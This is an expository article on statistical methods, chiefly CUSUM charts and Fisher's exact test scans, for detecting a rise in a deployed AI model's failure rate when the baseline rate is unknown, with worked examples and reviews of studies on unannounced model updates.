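# Detecting changes in the failure rate of a deployed AI model when the baseline is unknown: Fisher's exact test or CUSUM

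## Detecting a change in a failure rate when the old rate is unknown

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics concerned with detecting, while data are still arriving, that the process producing them has changed. Much of it comes from factory quality control, where inspectors want to know quickly when a machine starts making more defective parts. Operators of AI models now face a similar problem. An operator checks some or all of a deployed language model's outputs and records a failure flag for each one, which is 1 if a reviewer or an automatic classifier judged the output a failure or a harm, and 0 if not. The number of outputs checked is the exposure. The operator wants to learn of a rise in the failure rate soon after it happens, but serious failures are rare and there is usually no reliable figure for how often they occurred before.

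### The model and an example

The simplest description of such a stream is the one that Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, adopt. Each flag is a Bernoulli draw, the toss of a biased coin. Up to some position τ in the stream, the change point, the coin shows 1 with probability θ0, the baseline rate. After τ it shows 1 with probability θ1:

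P(flag t = 1) = θ0 if t ≤ τ, and θ1 if t > τ.

The operator knows none of the three quantities. The statistical model assumes that the draws are independent, which real flags may not be. Ross and colleagues concentrate on increases in the rate, since those usually matter more. They handle multiple changes in a stream one at a time, restarting the monitor after each alarm and discarding the older data.

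Suppose an operator counts 2 flags in 20,000 checked outputs before an update and 5 flags in 10,000 after it. The observed rate has risen fivefold, from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, but this comparison is based on only seven flags.

### False alarms and delay

A monitor is a rule that decides, after each new flag, whether to raise an alarm. Its ARL0 (average run length) is the average number of observations until a false alarm when nothing has changed. Its detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. A monitor's ARL0 can vary with the old rate θ0, which is unknown here. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) therefore takes the smallest average over all the no-change distributions that the model allows. A promised ARL0 of 100,000 then has to hold whatever the old rate was.

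A crude monitor illustrates the trade-off between the two quantities. The example assumes that the true rates are known and equal to the observed ones, 1 and 5 in 10,000. The operator divides the stream into blocks of 10,000 checked outputs and raises an alarm at the end of any block with enough flags. A block contains one flag on average before the change and five after it, and the counts can be modeled with a Poisson distribution, the usual approximation for counts of rare events. The delays below assume that the change falls at the start of a block.

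| Flags in a block that trigger an alarm | ARL0 (outputs) | Chance of a false alarm in the first million outputs | Average delay (outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 125,000 | over 99% | 11,400 |
| 4 or more | 530,000 | 85% | 13,600 |
| 5 or more | 2.7 million | 31% | 17,900 |
| 6 or more | 16.8 million | 6% | 26,000 |

Moving the limit from three flags to six makes false alarms about 135 times rarer and more than doubles the delay. More sophisticated monitors achieve a better balance, but reducing false alarms still increases their delay. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) plots worst-case delay against the logarithm of the ARL0 for two classical procedures and finds a straight line. Its slope is one divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average observation provides for the new rate over the old. With rates of 1 and 5 in 10,000,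 each tenfold increase in ARL0 adds roughly 5,700 checked outputs to the worst-case delay.

The calculations above assume that the old failure rate, θ0, is known. If it was really 2 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the five-flag limit would raise a false alarm about every 190,000 outputs instead of every 2.7 million, about fourteen times as often as planned.

An ARL0 is also a fairly weak guarantee, because it is only an average. The five-flag rule has an ARL0 of 2.7 million outputs but still has a 31% chance of a false alarm in its first million, and it is certain to raise one if left running forever. The false-alarm probability is the chance that a monitor ever raises an alarm when nothing has changed. To hold it to 5%, an operator needs a monitor that becomes harder to trigger over time, which means it takes longer to detect a real change. For a change in a mean, according to Saha and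 Ramdas, the extra delay grows with the logarithm of the number of observations before the change.

When the baseline is unknown, the monitor must, with 95% probability, never raise an alarm on a stream that had the high rate from its first output, because that stream contains no change. A stream whose rate rose after the first few thousand outputs can look just like that one by chance. The monitor therefore always has some probability of never detecting a real change, which makes the average delay infinite. For this stricter guarantee, Saha and Ramdas instead give a bound on the delay that holds with high probability.

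Some operators may want something in between. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) proposes limiting the chance of at least one false alarm in any window of fixed length, such as 30 days. This is probably closest to how an on-call team thinks about its alarms.

### What "exact" and "asymptotic" mean

A guarantee is exact if it holds at the number of observations the operator has, and asymptotic if its justification applies only in a limit, such as infinitely many observations. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) bases this distinction on the test statistic's distribution under no change. If that distribution is the same for every process the model allows, a critical value taken from it keeps the error rate at or below its nominal level in a sample of any size. If only the limiting distribution is the same, the error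 rate may exceed that level in a finite sample.

When flags are rare, the gap can be large. With the five-flag limit and one flag expected per block, the Poisson calculation gives a false alarm in 0.37% of blocks. The bell-curve approximation, even with the standard correction for whole numbers, gives 0.023%, about sixteen times too low. An operator who relied on it would expect a false alarm every 43 million outputs and get one every 2.7 million. The approximation is poor despite the ten thousand observations in each block because its accuracy depends on the expected number of flags, which is only one. Ross and colleagues raise the same concern about streams that change often, which have too few observations between changes for asymptotic results to be reliable.

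*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports a classical proof that CUSUM, the standard chart for this job, is asymptotically optimal by a worst-case measure of delay as the mean time to false alarm (ARL0) goes to infinity. This result concerns detection speed and does not establish whether a particular alarm limit delivers the ARL0 that the operator wanted. A later review, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), describes CUSUM as exactly optimal by the same measure. Simulations give some reason for caution about asymptotic results. In Saha and Ramdas's theory, the extra delay from controlling the false-alarm probability becomes a negligible share of the total delay as the permitted probability shrinks, provided the change does not come too late. But in the experiments of *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025), detectors that controlled the false-alarm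 probability were significantly slower on average than those that controlled the ARL0.

### Known releases, silent changes and drift

People ask "has the failure rate gone up?" in at least three situations, and the statistics differ.

A company that releases a new version of its own model knows the date on which the failure rate may have changed, so it can compare the failure counts before and after that date. Because this single split of the data is fixed in advance, an ordinary two-sample test is enough if the company makes the comparison only once.

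A business that rents another company's model may not know that a new version has been released, so it has to estimate from the data both when any change happened and how large it was. Song points out that a threshold calibrated for a date chosen beforehand may no longer control the test's error rate when applied to the most striking of many candidate dates. Even if the failure rate is constant, chance will make it appear to rise after some of those dates. A live monitor compounds the problem because it repeats the search for a date with every new output.

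The failure rate can also drift while the model version stays the same. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists as causes shifts in the mix of prompts, new kinds of users, revisions to the document collections that the model searches, and new patterns of attack. Such drift may be gradual, and a statistical model with a single jump from θ0 to θ1 is then only an approximation. Failure flags alone do not show whether the model changed or the way people use it did. To find out, an operator also has to send the model a fixed set of test prompts.

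Xie's article, written in June 2026 as an invited discussion for *The American Statistician*, argues generally for treating the monitoring of deployed models as change-point detection. It views a deployed model as a process that runs over time, so the useful question after release is whether the system's behaviour has changed. Each completed interaction gets a score for some property, such as safety or calibration; a failure flag is the simplest such score. The scores follow one distribution before an unknown time and another after it, and an alarm goes off when a running statistic crosses a limit chosen to control false alarms. An alarm could then lead to recalibration, an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. The article is a position piece and reports no experiments. Its method also requires the operator to estimate the score's "reference behavior", which is the hard part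 when failures are rare and updates are frequent.

### How often models change without notice

There is fairly good evidence that hosted models change unannounced. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 endpoints, the addresses through which customers send requests to a hosted model. They looked for prompts for which the model's most likely first words had almost equal probabilities, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter which word it produces. Every day for 23 days, they sent each endpoint up to five such prompts, three times each. Eight endpoints showed a persistent change. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the host, Together AI, had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

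An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), used a richer signal, the probabilities that each model assigned to its first word. The team queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and compared these probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and none at the 19 that OpenAI ran. When they asked providers about some of the suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not share details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

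The earlier study reports 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, while the later one found eight changed endpoints out of 53 in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. The later sample consisted of cheap endpoints, and the earlier study used a very strict threshold for calling something a change, so neither rate should be applied to a particular provider. Both studies also measured shifts in output on test prompts, and a model's output can shift without the model failing more often. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) look more directly at failures in *Test Before You Deploy*. They warn that unannounced updates can cause regressions, including in safety constraints, and their exploratory tests across several model versions found regressions in particular risk areas that overall scores had missed.

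Release notes are not a reliable record of changes to a model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that only two explicitly flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. The paper counts as silent any undisclosed change that materially affects what users see, including a new system prompt or safety classifier around an unchanged model. A model can also change while its name stays the same. Over nineteen months, DeepSeek served ten successive releases under the identifier "deepseek-chat", all of them listed in its public release notes.

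### Why there is no baseline

Ten releases in nineteen months is about one every two months. An operator who checks 10,000 outputs a month, at a true rate of 1 in 10,000, will see about two flags between releases. That is too few to estimate the rate precisely. At the usual 95% level, 2 flags in 20,000 outputs are compatible with any true rate from about 0.12 to 3.6 in 10,000, a thirtyfold range.

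Pooling the counts from older versions would narrow that range if the versions shared a failure rate, but each update may change θ0. A new version also starts with no recorded incidents, which is only weak evidence that its failure rate is low. Even 1,000 outputs without a failure are compatible with a rate of 3 in 1,000, thirty times the old estimate.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) advises operators to write down how many false alarms they will tolerate, and to recalibrate detection thresholds and statistical baselines on a regular schedule, such as monthly or quarterly, and again after model updates, changes to safety filters or large shifts in the data. This is sensible, but it leaves open how to set a new baseline when the new version has produced two flags or none. And if the update itself made the model worse, an operator who takes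 the baseline from the weeks after it will treat the higher rate, 5 in 10,000, as normal. The paper also recommends a complete, time-stamped record of every configuration change, which may help more than it seems to. An operator who controls the system can then compare failure rates before and after a known date instead of searching over unknown dates.

Statisticians handle the missing baseline in three main ways. Some estimate the old rate from early data and then run a CUSUM chart, a score that rises with each failure and falls slowly otherwise. They favor CUSUM because few methods detect a change faster when the estimate is about right. Ross and colleagues avoid needing a baseline by using Fisher's exact test, which compares two failure counts without needing their common rate. They apply the test at every possible split of the stream and do so again after every new observation. A newer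 group builds monitors from e-values, measures of evidence whose false-alarm guarantee holds however often the operator checks.

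## The case for CUSUM with an estimated baseline

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart compares how well the old failure rate and a higher one explain the recent flags, and raises an alarm when the higher rate explains them much better. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, by Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues, reports that the largest known use was at the chemical company DuPont, which ran more than 100,000 of these charts a day.

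If an operator can specify the old failure rate and the rise worth detecting, no monitor is faster than CUSUM by the usual worst-case measure. CUSUM also needs little memory, since it stores only its current score. When the old rate is unknown, the operator has to estimate it and allow for error in the estimate. How hard this is depends mostly on how many failures the operator has already seen.

### How the chart works

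Suppose for now that the operator knows the old rate θ0 and has chosen a new rate θ1 to watch for. A failure has probability θ1 at the new rate and θ0 at the old one, so each failure favors the new rate by a factor of θ1/θ0. A clean output has a factor of (1 − θ1)/(1 − θ0), which is slightly below 1 and so counts against the new rate. These factors are called likelihood ratios. For independent flags they multiply, so their logarithms add. The logarithm for a single flag x_t, which is 1 or 0, is

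x_t × r2 − r1,

where r1 = −log[(1 − θ1)/(1 − θ0)] and r2 = log[θ1(1 − θ0)/(θ0(1 − θ1))].

If the rate changed just after some position s, the evidence for the change is the sum of these logarithms from s + 1 to the present. The operator does not know s and so uses the position that gives the largest sum. There is no need to try them all. Once a running sum falls below zero, the flags in it count against a change on balance, and leaving them out gives a larger total. The sum can therefore restart from zero. Dividing everything by r2 makes each failure worth about one point and gives the Bernoulli CUSUM in the form that Ross and colleagues use:

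C_0 = 0

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + x_t − k), with k = r1/r2.

The chart raises an alarm when C_t exceeds a limit, h.

With rates of 1 and 5 in 10,000, r1 is about 0.00040 and r2 about 1.61, so k is about 0.00025. Each clean output lowers the score by about 1/4,000 of a point, so about 4,000 of them cancel one failure. At the old rate, failures arrive every 10,000 outputs on average, so the score usually returns to zero between them. At the new rate, they arrive every 2,000 outputs on average, so the score climbs.

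If failures arrive as a Poisson process, a limit of 3.7 gives this chart an ARL0 of 2.7 million outputs. Starting from zero, the score crosses that limit when four failures fall within about 1,200 outputs, five within 5,200 or six within 9,300. The rule from the earlier example, which raised an alarm at five flags in a block of 10,000, had the same ARL0 and an average delay of 17,900 outputs. The CUSUM's average delay is 13,700 outputs in the worst case, when the score is at zero as the rate rises. It is faster because it can raise an alarm before the end of a block, and because it doesn't split a cluster of failures between two blocks.

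An operator who knows when a new version went live can also give the chart a head start by setting the score to half its limit on that date. In the example, this cuts the delay from 13,700 outputs to 8,800 if the new version is worse from its first output. It lowers the ARL0 by only about 2%. Saccucci and colleagues recommend a head start of this size, and DuPont almost always used one.

### Which parts are asymptotic

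An operator can use CUSUM without relying on asymptotic results. The common objection that its guarantees are asymptotic applies to one famous theorem about CUSUM and to some published alarm limits.

The theorem is the asymptotic optimality result mentioned earlier, which Gary Lorden proved in 1971. He measured a monitor by its worst average delay, over all possible change points and all possible runs of flags before the change. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, the result holds "to first order", which means that the ratio of CUSUM's delay to the best possible delay approaches 1 as the required ARL0 grows. The two delays can still differ widely at any particular ARL0. The proof uses an alarm limit equal to the logarithm of the required ARL0. For 2.7 million outputs that is 14.8, or 9.2 points on the scale above, where one failure counts as one point. A chart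 with that limit would have a true ARL0 of about 19 billion outputs, so false alarms would be far rarer than intended, but it would take 35,600 outputs to detect the rise instead of 13,700.

In 1986, Moustakides removed the need for a limiting argument, as *Quickest Change Detection* reports. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) sets out his result formally. Among all monitors whose average time to a false alarm is at least a required value, a CUSUM with a constant limit has the smallest worst-case delay, and the required value determines the limit. The result assumes that the failure rates before and after the change are the ones for which the operator tuned the chart.

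The alarm limit can also be set without asymptotic theory. Ross and colleagues mention two ways, a published approximation and simulation. Saccucci and colleagues use a third, exact method. If k is a fraction such as 1/61, the score can only be a multiple of 1/61, and its next value depends only on its present value and the next flag. The score is then a Markov chain, and solving a set of linear equations, one for each possible value, gives its average time to an alarm. In their example, with rates of 1 and 2.5 in 100, the score has 320 possible values below the limit, and the ARL0 is 29,248.55 items.

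Because the score moves in steps, an operator cannot always set the ARL0 to exactly the chosen value. Ross and colleagues aimed for 500 observations and usually got between 500 and 600, but for a change from 10% to 90% they found no limit with an ARL0 between 400 and 800. This matters less for rare failures, because with k near 1/4,000 the score has thousands of possible values and the operator can adjust the limit finely.

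The operator can compute the false-alarm rate to any desired accuracy, but only when the baseline failure rate θ0 is known, because the computation takes θ0 as an input.

### What a wrong baseline does

The table gives the ARL0 of the chart above, with its limit of 3.7, when the old rate differs from the 1 in 10,000 the operator assumed.

| True old rate (in 10,000) | ARL0 (checked outputs) |
|---|---|
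| 0.74 | 11.6 million |
| 1 (as assumed) | 2.7 million |
| 1.32 | 750,000 |
| 2 | 135,000 |
| 3.6 | 26,000 |

If the true failure rate is twice the assumed one, the optimal chart gives false alarms twenty times as often, compared with fourteen times for the block rule. The optimal chart is affected more because it is more sensitive to small differences between rates, and an error in the baseline has the same effect on it as a small change that has already happened.

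The last row of the table is a real possibility, because the operator's 2 flags in 20,000 outputs are consistent with any true rate from 0.12 to 3.6 in 10,000. If that row applies, an operator who checks 10,000 outputs a month and expects a false alarm every 22 years would get one about every eleven weeks.

An old rate below the assumed one has the opposite effect and delays the alarm. Suppose the old rate was really 0.2 in 10,000, which is also well within the range. A fivefold rise would take it to 1 in 10,000, the rate the chart treats as normal. The chart would then take 2.7 million outputs on average to raise an alarm, so in practice the operator would never learn of the change.

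More data help, but slowly. If an operator had seen 50 failures in 500,000 outputs, the 95% interval for the failure rate would be 0.74 to 1.32 in 10,000, and the ARL0 could still be anywhere from 750,000 to 11.6 million (see table).

Jones and Steiner (2012), in *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance*, used real medical data to measure this effect. They started with 6,994 patients who had coronary bypass surgery in the UK between 1992 and 1998, 6.6% of whom died within 30 days. They treated this cohort as the true population and drew 1,000 random samples from it, each representing the baseline data a hospital might have collected. For each sample, they found the alarm limit that appeared to give an ARL0 of 1,000 patients, then calculated the ARL0 that this limit would actually produce in the full cohort. Their charts adjusted for each patient's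 risk before surgery, which matters when the mix of cases changes.

Jones and Steiner found that with about 50 deaths in the baseline sample, the true ARL0 ranged from 564 to 1,420 patients. The time to detect a doubling of the odds of death ranged from 86 to 125 patients, against an expected 110. The spread shrank with more deaths. The standard deviation of the true ARL0 was 132 patients with 50 deaths, 89 with 100 and 57 with 250. Raising the number of patients had much the same effect as raising the death rate, so the spread depends mainly on the number of deaths. Giving every patient the same risk reduced the standard deviation only from 89 to 80, and Jones and Steiner conclude that most of the error comes from uncertainty about the overall death rate. Their finding is therefore relevant to plain failure flags, which have no risk model.

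These figures probably understate the problem. In the procedure Jones and Steiner describe, each sample determines only the alarm limit, and the points for each death and survival still come from the true risk model. A real operator also has to compute the points from the estimated rate, so k will be wrong as well as h. That is one reason the range for 50 failures in the table is so much wider than theirs. The others are that the chart in the table is designed to detect a fivefold rise and has a much longer ARL0. In their simulations, doubling the target ARL0 roughly doubled its standard deviation.

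Lee, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Parameter Estimation on Upper‐sided Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts*, studied the version of the chart that an operator of an AI model would use. They found that estimating the baseline affects this chart more than it affects a simpler chart based only on the gap between consecutive failures. They warn that when failures are rare, an accurate estimate may need a very large and often unrealistic sample, and they strongly recommend finding a continuous quantity to monitor instead. For a language model, this could be an automatic classifier's numerical harm score before a cutoff converts it to 0 or 1. Such a score gives some information about every output, though a shift in the average score need not mean that serious failures have become more common.

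### Limits that allow for estimation error

Defenders of CUSUM have long known about this weakness and have several ways of dealing with it. An obvious one is to adjust the limit until the ARL0 is right on average over all the baseline samples an operator might have drawn, but Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) show in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* that this makes short times between false alarms more common. A few samples produce extremely long times and raise the average, so the adjustment lowers the limit. An operator also has only one baseline sample and must use the chart it produces.

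A better aim is a limit that gives at least the promised ARL0 for, for example, 90% or 95% of possible baseline samples. In *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (2020), Does, Goedhart and Woodall review the work on this criterion and prefer it to criteria based on averages. The alternative is to collect so much baseline data that the estimation error no longer matters, but they report that studies of this option invariably find that it requires an impractically large amount.

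Gandy and Kvaløy find the safer limit with the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples by resampling the existing data. The operator draws many artificial baseline samples from the real one and calculates how far the limit from each falls short of the limit the chart needs. The operator then raises the real limit enough to cover all but the largest 5% or 10% of these shortfalls. In their simulations with bell-curve data and 50 baseline observations, an uncorrected chart with a target ARL0 of 100 had a true ARL0 below 50 more than a fifth of the time. With the correction, the ARL0 reached 100 in about 90% of cases, as intended, and detection was only slightly slower. Jones and Steiner propose nearly the same correction for the surgical data. With 100 deaths in the baseline, raising the limit from 2.71 to 2.84 kept the ARL0 at or above 1,000 in 95% of samples.

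This is good evidence that the method works with 50 measurements or 100 deaths. But Gandy and Kvaløy prove the guarantee only asymptotically, as the number of baseline observations grows, and for failure flags the relevant number is the count of failures. With 2 flags in 20,000 outputs, 13.5% of the artificial samples contain no failures. In those samples the estimated rate is zero, so r2 does not exist and the operator cannot set up the chart. The operator can't ignore these samples, because a limit meant to cover 95% of samples can leave out only 5%, and low estimates cause frequent false alarms. If the real baseline contains no failures, neither does any artificial sample, and the bootstrap estimate of the uncertainty is zero.

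The operator can avoid the bootstrap by tuning the chart to an upper confidence limit for the old rate. For 2 flags in 20,000 outputs, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3.1 in 10,000. Suppose the operator still wants to detect a rise to 5 in 10,000 and sets the chart's limit to give an ARL0 of 2.7 million at an old rate of 3.1 in 10,000. The ARL0 is then at least that long for 95% of possible baseline samples, even with very few failures. However, the chart detects the rise more slowly, because it now takes about 2,500 clean outputs to cancel a failure and the chart's limit is 9.9 points. If the old rate was really 1 in 10,000, the average delay is about 81,000 outputs, six times as long as with the correct baseline. That is eight months at 10,000 checked outputs a month, enough time for about four new versions at the pace of DeepSeek's releases.

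Even this stops working when the baseline contains no failures. After 1,000 outputs without a failure, the upper limit on the old rate is 30 in 10,000, six times the rate the operator wants to detect. Lowering the limit to 5 in 10,000 takes about 6,000 such outputs, and the limit then equals the new rate, so there is still no increase for the chart to detect.

### Bayesian estimates and continued updating

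When the baseline contains no failures, Lee and colleagues recommend a Bayes estimate, which combines the data with the operator's prior belief about the failure rate and is never zero. The prior belief can be expressed as imaginary data. An operator whose belief is equivalent to having seen one failure in 10,000 outputs, and who then sees 1,000 outputs with no failures, gets an estimate of 1 in 11,000, or 0.9 in 10,000. An operator who starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gets 10 in 10,000 from the same data. The estimates differ elevenfold only because the operators' prior beliefs differ.

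With 2 flags in 20,000, the two operators' estimates are much closer, at 1.0 and 1.5 in 10,000. Even that gap matters, because a chart tuned for a rate of 1.0 has only about a sixth of its planned ARL0 if the true rate is 1.5. A Bayes estimate is also a single number, and using it does not reduce the uncertainty around it. The method is most useful when the operator has good outside knowledge. For a deployed model, the natural source is the previous version's failure record, but, as with pooling counts across versions, the update may have changed the rate.

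Jones and Steiner suggest that people with little baseline data start monitoring anyway and keep updating the estimate as observations arrive. For some kinds of data, "self-starting" CUSUM charts build in this updating. Both approaches avoid a long wait before monitoring begins. At 1 failure in 10,000 and 10,000 checked outputs a month, even the smallest of Jones and Steiner's baselines, with about 50 events, would take more than four years to collect.

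Jones and Steiner warn that the new observations used to update the baseline must come from a period in which the rate had not changed. Suppose the operator in the running example keeps updating through the month with 5 flags in 10,000 outputs. The baseline estimate rises from 1 to 2.3 in 10,000, which hides part of the increase that the chart should detect. An operator can reduce this effect by leaving the most recent outputs out of the estimate. However, a chart that is slow to detect changes requires leaving out more outputs, and with frequent releases there may be few earlier ones left to estimate from.

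### CUSUM in use on AI models

The best-developed use of CUSUM on AI models is in medical imaging, where researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and several universities have tested it. In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues monitored a model that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. They tracked its daily specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. They ran the model on 100 exams a day for 60 simulated days, then applied a noise filter to the images for another 60 days, which raised the specificity from 83.7% to 87.6%. Over 1,000 repetitions, one CUSUM setting detected the change after about four days on average, with about 990 days between false alarms. A more sensitive setting took about three days, with 285 days between false alarms.

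The baseline here, sixty days at 100 exams a day, contains about 980 false positives, far more than the two flags in 20,000, so the chart starts from a well-estimated error rate. The paper lists the need for such a period as a limitation, because a clinic has to run the system for a while under stable conditions to establish the normal mean and standard deviation.

A follow-up study from July 2026, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues), used a CUSUM chart to track how often a breast-imaging model calls exams negative. The chart detected a drift of 1.5 standard deviations within an average of five days, with about 293 days between false alarms. According to the study, the chart should raise almost no false alarms in 60 days with 40 exams a day and suitable settings. The study also shows that CUSUM can work without the correct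 diagnosis for each patient, which matters for language models too, since nobody checks most of their outputs. But to measure drift in standard deviations, the operator must already know how much the rate normally varies.

Other medical projects make similar assumptions. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, uses CUSUM to detect when an imaging model begins to report a finding too often or too rarely. It estimates the expected frequencies with statistical models fitted only to baseline cases. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* favors CUSUM for monitoring the images that go into such models, because it detects small, gradual changes well and needs little computing power.

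The FDA has also released a free monitoring tool, AIM-CU. According to the FDA's *AIM-CU documentation*, the tool selects chart settings for an acceptable false-alarm rate and estimates how long detection will take. The documentation also states that using the code does not imply FDA endorsement or bring any advantage in regulatory decisions. AIM-CU is part of a research program, described in the FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*, that develops ways to detect changes in medical AI in clinical use.

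AIM-CU's code, Prathapan's *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM)*, calculates the baseline mean and standard deviation from an initial run of observations that the user considers stable, 30 by default. The tool's *Methods* page gives a default alarm limit of four of these standard deviations. This is reasonable for a measure such as specificity, which has a fairly steady value every day and is the kind of measure the developers built the tool for.

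The tool is prone to false alarms when failures are rare. An operator who checks 10,000 outputs a month could enter the failure rate for each day and use the first 30 days as the baseline. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that those days contain no failure. The standard deviation and the alarm limit are then both zero, so by the tool's formulas the next failure sets off an alarm. It is equally likely that the 30 days contain exactly one failure, and the limit is then still low enough for the next failure to cross it. With the default settings, about three in four such operators would therefore get a false alarm from the first failure after the baseline period, even though the true failure rate had not changed.

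## The case for scanning with Fisher's exact test

An operator with few recorded failures can avoid estimating the baseline failure rate by applying Fisher's exact test at every possible split of the stream. Ross and colleagues published this method, the Fisher scan, in *Computational Statistics* in April 2013.

The scan needs only the flags and a target ARL0, but it is slow to detect a change that comes before the stream contains many failures.

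### One comparison at a known date

The test starts from a table of counts with two rows and two columns. In the running example the counts are:

| | Failures | Clean outputs | Total checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2 | 19,998 | 20,000 |
| After the update | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |
| Total | 7 | 29,993 | 30,000 |

Suppose the update changed nothing, so that all 30,000 outputs had the same failure probability θ. Write t for the total number of outputs, k for the number before the update and s for the total number of flags. The probability of a flags before the update and s − a after it is

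C(k, a) × C(t − k, s − a) × θ^s × (1 − θ)^(t − s),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The probability of s flags in total, wherever they fall, is

C(t, s) × θ^s × (1 − θ)^(t − s).

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the probability of this split when the total is s:

P(a early flags, given s in total) = C(k, a) × C(t − k, s − a) / C(t, s).

The terms containing θ cancel, leaving the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing colored balls from an urn without putting them back. If the failure rate never changed, the seven flags are equally likely to occupy any seven of the 30,000 positions, whether the rate was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10.

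Each of the seven flags therefore has a two-in-three chance of falling in the first 20,000 outputs. The probability that none of them does is 0.0005. The probability is 0.0064 for exactly one and 0.0384 for exactly two. The one-sided p-value is the probability of an early count as low as the observed one or lower, which is the sum of these three numbers, about 0.045. In general,

p = the sum of P(i early flags, given s in total) for i from 0 to the observed early count.

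Ross and colleagues describe this sum correctly in words, but their printed formula runs from 1 to k, so a test coded from it will give wrong p-values.

A p-value of 0.045 is modest evidence that the update made the model worse, and it depends heavily on each flag. If a second reviewer judged one of the five later failures harmless, the p-value would rise to 0.10.

With so few flags the test is also cautious, because only a few p-values are possible. Ronald Fisher is said to have devised it to check a colleague's claim that she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. He could fix in advance how many cups of each kind there were and how many she would name. An operator can't fix the number of failures, so the test considers only streams with the same total. For seven flags and this split, the possible p-values below 0.2 are 0.0005, 0.007, 0.045 and 0.17. Other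 totals also leave gaps, and with one or two flags no result can reach 5%. If the true rate was 1 in 10,000 throughout, an operator who used a 5% cutoff would wrongly report a rise in only about 1.7% of such comparisons. Some statisticians regard this as wasted power and prefer alternatives such as Boschloo's test, which is also exact and never less powerful than Fisher's.

### Searching every possible date

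If the operator doesn't know when the model changed, k is unknown too. Ross and colleagues compute the p-value at every possible k and convert each one to a score,

F = 1 − p,

so that a higher score means stronger evidence of a rise. They then take the highest score over all the splits, and the k that produces it becomes the estimate of the change point.

Suppose the seven flags in the running example occurred at outputs 7,000, 15,000, 21,000, 22,000, 25,000, 27,000 and 29,000. The operator looks back from output 30,000, and the table gives the score just before each flag and at the release date.

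| Split at output | Early flags | Late flags | p | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0 | 7 | 0.156 | 0.844 |
| 15,000 | 1 | 6 | 0.063 | 0.938 |
| 20,000 (release) | 2 | 5 | 0.045 | 0.955 |
| 21,000 | 2 | 5 | 0.029 | 0.971 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 4 | 0.087 | 0.913 |
| 25,000 | 4 | 3 | 0.096 | 0.904 |
| 27,000 | 5 | 2 | 0.150 | 0.850 |
| 29,000 | 6 | 1 | 0.211 | 0.789 |

The best split is just before the third flag, 1,000 outputs after the true release date. Its p-value is 0.029, lower than the 0.045 at the release date, because the scan selects the split with the lowest p-value. Any search over dates therefore needs a stricter threshold than a single test.

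A scan also includes very lopsided splits, such as the newest two outputs against all the others. Ross (2013), in *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters*, shows why these splits cause trouble for monitors that rely on large-sample approximations. For normally distributed measurements, a standard likelihood-ratio statistic should in theory average 2 at every split when nothing has changed. Even after a common correction, it averages 2.30 when one side has two observations and 2.08 when one side has three, however long the stream is. These inflated values raise the alarm threshold and slow detection. The monitor can't skip the lopsided splits, because a fast alarm has to come from only a few observations after the change.

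A good argument for using Fisher's test in a scan is that its p-value at any single split is exact, even when one side contains only one output.

When the monitor restarts after an alarm, it begins from the estimated change point. *Parametric and Nonparametric Sequential Change Detection in R* (Ross, 2015) gives an example from a related scan, which raised an alarm at observation 53, estimated that the change came after observation 49, and restarted at observation 50. The few observations between the change and the alarm become the first data on the new rate. With failure flags, the best split always lies just before a flag, so the new record opens with a failure and usually with a cluster of them. In the earlier failure-flag example, it would open with five flags in 9,000 outputs. If that cluster was partly due to chance, the new record overstates the failure rate at first, which makes a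 further rise harder to detect.

### Smoothing and thresholds

Because F can take only a few values at each split, a threshold may produce either too many false alarms or too few, with no setting in between. Ross and colleagues reduce this problem by smoothing the scores along the stream. For a fixed time t they compute

Y_1 = F_1

Y_k = (1 − λ) × Y_(k−1) + λ × F_k

and use the largest Y instead of the largest F. With λ = 0.1, each smoothed score is one tenth the current score and nine tenths the running average of the scores at earlier splits. This gives the statistic many more possible values. A real change tends to raise the scores at many neighboring splits, so the smoothing removes little of the evidence for it.

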